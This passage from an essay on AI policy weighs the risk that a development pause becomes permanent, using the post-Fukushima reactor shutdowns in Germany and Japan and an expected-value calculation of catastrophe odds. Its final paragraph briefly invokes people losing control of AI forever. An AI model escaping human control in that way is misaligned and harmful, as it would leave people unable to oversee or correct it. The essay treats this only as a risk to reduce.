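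People who worry about a permanent stop can point to nuclear power. After the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, Germany shut its oldest reactors for what it said would be three months. They never restarted, and the country closed its last reactors in 2023. But Germany had already passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002, so the pause hastened something that many Germans wanted anyway.

Japan had no reactors running by September 2013. Its new regulator had issued safety standards that July, and the first reactor to meet them restarted in August 2015. Many others were still closed a decade later. The experience of the two countries suggests that a temporary halt can become permanent where the public already opposes the technology, and that a written standard gives operators a way to restart, though the process may be slow.

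How much the risk of a never-ending pause should count depends on how much danger the pause removes. Suppose AI has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe without a pause and a 10 percent chance with one, and that the pause has a 2 percent chance of never ending. The chance of getting AI's benefits safely is 80 percent without the pause and 0.98 × 0.90, or about 88 percent, with it. The pause would make this outcome less likely only if the chance of a permanent stop exceeded about 11 percent. This comparison is harsh on the pause because it treats a permanent stop as equal to a catastrophe, even though people would still be alive and in control of their future.

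But if the pause lowered the danger only from 20 percent to 19, a 2 percent chance of never restarting would outweigh the benefit. Someone who thinks safety research achieves little should therefore worry much more about a permanent stop than someone who expects it to succeed.

This calculation leaves out the harm that some people would die during a long but temporary wait from diseases that AI might have helped to cure. These deaths are a strong argument against such a wait if one cares most about people alive today. Those who give equal weight to future generations will see the harm from a five-year delay as small compared with the benefit of lowering the chance that people lose control of AI forever.
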